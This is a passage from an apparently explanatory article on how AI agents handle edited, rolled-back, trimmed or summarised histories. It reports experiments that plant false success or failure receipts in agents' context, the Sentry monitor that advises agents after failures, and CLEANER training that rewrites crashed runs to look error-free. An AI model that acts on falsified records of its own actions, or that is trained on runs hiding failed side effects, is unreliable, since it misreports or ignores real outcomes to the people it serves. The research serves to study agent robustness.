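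The agents' next actions explain much of this. In 40 of the tasks, the change was to add a new record, such as the draft. If the record was missing and the receipt correctly reported a failure, GPT-5.5 created it again in 70% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 91%. If the receipt falsely reported success, each did so in only about 55% of runs. When the record was there but the receipt reported a failure, Claude Sonnet 5 created a duplicate in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true success receipt.

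Agents replaced the missing record about half the time despite being told that it existed, so they didn't simply believe the receipts. The set-up may have encouraged them to check, because every run began with a message saying that the Python session was new and that the agent should refetch any values it needed.

The researchers repeated the experiment with six more models. The table gives the effect of a success receipt compared with a failure receipt, in percentage points. Because of rounding, the last column can be a point off from the difference between the other two.

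| Model | Change missing | Change present | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −44 | +16 | +60 |
| GPT-4o | −42 | +18 | +60 |
| Grok 4.6 | −29 | +15 | +44 |
| GPT-5.5 | −26 | +13 | +39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −15 | +9 | +24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8 | +8 | +15 |
| GPT-5 | −10 | +5 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | +2 | +3 | +2 |

The interaction was positive in six models at the researchers' chosen confidence level of 97.5%, and in a seventh, GPT-5, at 95%. The exception, GPT-4o mini, repeated the original request in more than half its runs whatever the receipt and the database contained, so it may have been ignoring the receipt. Its age doesn't explain the result, because GPT-4o is from the same generation and showed one of the largest effects.

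Claude Sonnet 5 completed only 16–28% of the tasks in each of the four situations, so a false receipt could not lower its success rate by much. The effect sizes therefore do not show which models are more gullible.

The two receipts differed in content as well as in whether they were true. The failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success message was whatever the app normally returns, sometimes with the number of the new record. The explicit statement may prompt an agent to do the work again, which could account for some of the duplicates. Testing receipts with matching content would show how much of the 27 points remains.

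In these AppWorld tasks, the researchers had to create the disagreement between reported and actual results, because all 72 changes reported as successful in their original runs had taken effect. Less reliable services can produce it on their own. For example, the calendar ignored an outdated field, accepted the request anyway, and returned a success receipt for a meeting with no participants.

### Undoing the action as well

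When the receipt correctly reported whether the change had been made, the agents completed 45% of the AppWorld tasks with the change missing and 49% with it present. Having one more piece of work to do therefore lowered the completion rate only slightly, as long as the history showed that the work was unfinished. This favours rolling back the environment and the history together, which leaves the agent with less finished work but an accurate record of it. Pakhomov and colleagues list research systems that do this, such as AgentRewind, which saves matching checkpoints of the context and the environment.

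Claude Code has a similar feature for ordinary users. It saves the state of the code before each request, and a menu lets the user restore the code, the conversation or both. Restoring only the conversation deletes the record of the agent's edits but leaves the edits in the files. Restoring only the code undoes the edits but keeps the record of them, so the agent reads about changes that no longer exist, much like the AppWorld agents with a false success receipt. Users can have good reasons for either choice, but it would help to tell the agent what they have done.

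Even restoring both can leave a mismatch. Anthropic warns that the feature tracks only changes made with Claude's file-editing tools. Rewinding usually doesn't undo changes the agent made by running a shell command, or edits made by a second agent working for it. It also can't unsend an email or cancel a plane ticket. For those, a truthful note is safer, because deleting the record would hide something the agent still has to deal with.

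A complete rollback returns the agent to the point just before the mistake, with nothing to stop it from making the same mistake again. The repeated calls in Gumaan's experiment suggest that this is a real risk. Claude Code's menu puts the user's original request back in the input box, where the user can add a warning before resending it.

### Trimming a history that is mostly out of date

Deletion can also help when it removes old material in general rather than a particular mistake. Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Context, Better Agents*, tested this at Microsoft on hotel expenses. GPT-5 had to enter every item from a hotel bill into the company's accounting software under the right category until the unallocated amount was zero. One bill for $333.05 listed a room, two hotel taxes of $6.82 and $10.23, entertainment and room service. An agent that mistook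 the second tax for a duplicate and skipped it would leave $10.23 unallocated and fail the task.

Each action returned a description of the on-screen form, typically 500–3,000 tokens long. The researchers compared three ways of handling these descriptions on 50 bills, with five runs each.

| History | Completed | Tokens | Time for all 50 bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 71.0% | 1.48 million | 14.6 hours |
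| Last five tool calls | 79.0% | 0.54 million | 5.4 hours |
| Last five tool calls and a summary of earlier ones | 91.6% | 0.55 million | 5.8 hours |

With the full history, GPT-5 acted on an old version of the form in 34 of its 73 failures. Keeping only five calls cut these errors to 6, but the agent stopped too early in 18 runs, up from 9, presumably because it had lost track of how much work remained. With the summary, it stopped too early in only 3 runs and made 4 errors from old forms.

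Very little of this concerns the agent's own mistakes. Most of the removed text was correct when the software produced it but had since gone out of date, and the shorter context may have helped too. The results are evidence against keeping everything, but they don't show whether the record of a failure is worth keeping.

They do fit the experiments with frozen agents. Trimming left out old descriptions of the form without replacing them with false ones, and the form still held the items the agent had entered, so the agent could look at it again and see the unallocated amount. In CodeGym, by contrast, an agent's record was often the only trace of what it had already tried, and dropping old steps made Qwen3-8B repeat itself.

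The gains also depend on the model. Lodha and colleagues found that adding the summary raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate only from 92.0% to 94.5%. GPT-5 improved by about 20 points on travel bills and on meals and gifts, as it had on hotels, when it received a trimmed history with a summary instead of the full history.

A summary is riskier than plain trimming because it adds new statements, which may be false. If it records that the agent "booked the flight for the 14th" when the ticket is for the 13th, compaction has produced the same kind of false success that lowered recovery in the grid. Two pieces of advice from developers reduce this risk. Anthropic suggests telling Claude Code to preserve the full list of changed files whenever it compacts its history, which keeps a record of what actually changed. At Manus, Ji drops the text of a web page but keeps its address, so the agent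 can reread the page. For the trip to Lisbon, a good summary would include the booking reference so that the agent could look up the ticket.

Nobody has yet run the frozen-agent test on a whole compaction method. Pakhomov and colleagues changed one call or receipt at a time, or added one message, whereas a real summary rewrites hundreds of messages at once. They propose running compaction methods from the same saved moments to see which leave the agent better off.

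### Showing a lesson only after a failure

A developer can also keep the lesson from a mistake but hide it until the agent needs it. Ji, Lu and colleagues at Stanford did this in *Sentry* (2026). Sentry is a second process, running on the same model as the agent, that checks the agent's last five steps for problems. If an action isn't in a valid format, Sentry prompts the agent for a new one. If the agent is repeating itself or its reasoning doesn't match what it has observed, Sentry identifies the problem, retrieves up to five lessons from similar failures and uses them to advise the agent on its next step. Sentry then reads the following ten steps and stores a new lesson if the agent seems to have recovered.

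The researchers used Qwen3.5-9B as the agent to compare Sentry with other ways of intervening during a task. On the simulated shop WebShop, the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.170 without help, 0.264 with the best alternative and 0.468 with Sentry. On AppWorld, the agent passed 25.6% of the checks without help, 27.6% with the best alternative and 38.5% with Sentry. Sentry used about 54% more tokens than the unaided agent. It lengthened the average WebShop task by 7 seconds but shortened the average software repair by 32 seconds, probably because the agent spent less time stuck.

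Another comparison isolates the timing of the advice. The researchers gave Sentry a fixed set of lessons and tested it on new WebShop tasks. The reward was 0.364 when the agent saw lessons only after a failure, and 0.296 when the whole set was also permanently in its context. A lesson such as "broaden the search if nothing relevant comes up" helps an agent whose search has failed but distracts one that has found the right product. In one run with a different memory system, three such rules kept the agent comparing alternatives after it had found a match, and it never bought anything.

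Permanent lessons still led to a higher reward than no lessons, which gave 0.251, although the agent with permanent lessons also received them after failures. Advice at the wrong moment can do more harm. When Sentry intervened without first checking whether the agent needed help, the reward was 0.136, lower than with no system.

Ji and colleagues measured the effect of a single intervention by taking 200 points at which Sentry had stepped in and continuing the run from each one twice, once with Sentry's advice and once without. The agent got past the immediate problem in 60.5% of cases with the advice and 33.5% without. Its final score was higher with the advice in 74 cases, lower in 25 and the same in 101. The 60.5% and 33.5% figures are approximate because Sentry itself judged whether the agent had got past the problem, and people who reviewed a sample of such judgments agreed with them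 81.8% of the time. The final scores don't depend on these judgments.

Like the truthful note in the grid experiment, Sentry leaves the failure in the history and adds a message about it when the agent can act on it. But Sentry doesn't supply the right answer, and in the grid experiment a message that only identified the mistake had no measurable effect. The kind of failure probably matters, because an agent with a wrong item in its grid has to find the right one, whereas an agent stuck in a search loop may only need to try something else. Even so, Sentry was much less successful when agents got stuck on long software repairs, resolving 34% of those failures.

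### Training on runs with the errors removed

Removing errors from a history is safer when no agent has to act on the edited version. *CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) removes them during training. It trains small models to solve mathematics, science and programming problems using Python, and rewards only a correct final answer. If a model writes a program that crashes, corrects it and then gets the right answer, this reward unintentionally reinforces the broken program along with the corrected one.

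CLEANER edits these runs before the model learns from them, so that when the model fixed a crash, it appears to have got the program right the first time. When a program crashes, the model sees the error and gets up to three attempts to fix it. If one works, CLEANER replaces the broken program with the working one. It then measures how similar the text of the two programs is, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.5 or above, it treats the error as a slip, such as a typo, and keeps the original reasoning. Below 0.5, it treats the plan as wrong and also replaces the reasoning with what the model wrote when it fixed the program.

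After this training, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 72.7% on AIME 2024 and 67.1% on AIME 2025. After the same training without the edits, it scored 66.7% and 59.4%. Failed programs were also replaced while the model worked on these tests, so part of the gain could have come from a cleaner context. Without replacement during the tests, the model still scored 72.1% on AIME 2024 and 64.6% on AIME 2025, so most of the improvement came from training.

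The same edit made agents worse in the grid, but here the corrected program actually ran, and the record includes its real output. A crashed calculation also usually leaves nothing behind that later steps have to take into account. But if the failed program had sent half of a batch of invitations before it crashed, the cleaned-up run would teach the model to continue as if nobody had received one.

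Training only on clean runs could also bring back exposure bias, leaving a model unprepared for its own mistakes. CLEANER guarded against this in a 7-billion-parameter model by cleaning only 70% of its runs, so that it would still learn to debug from the errors in the other 30%. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 40.2% to 44.6%. Training the same model on fully cleaned runs and then giving it a history with planted errors would show whether it needs the uncleaned 30% to recover from mistakes.
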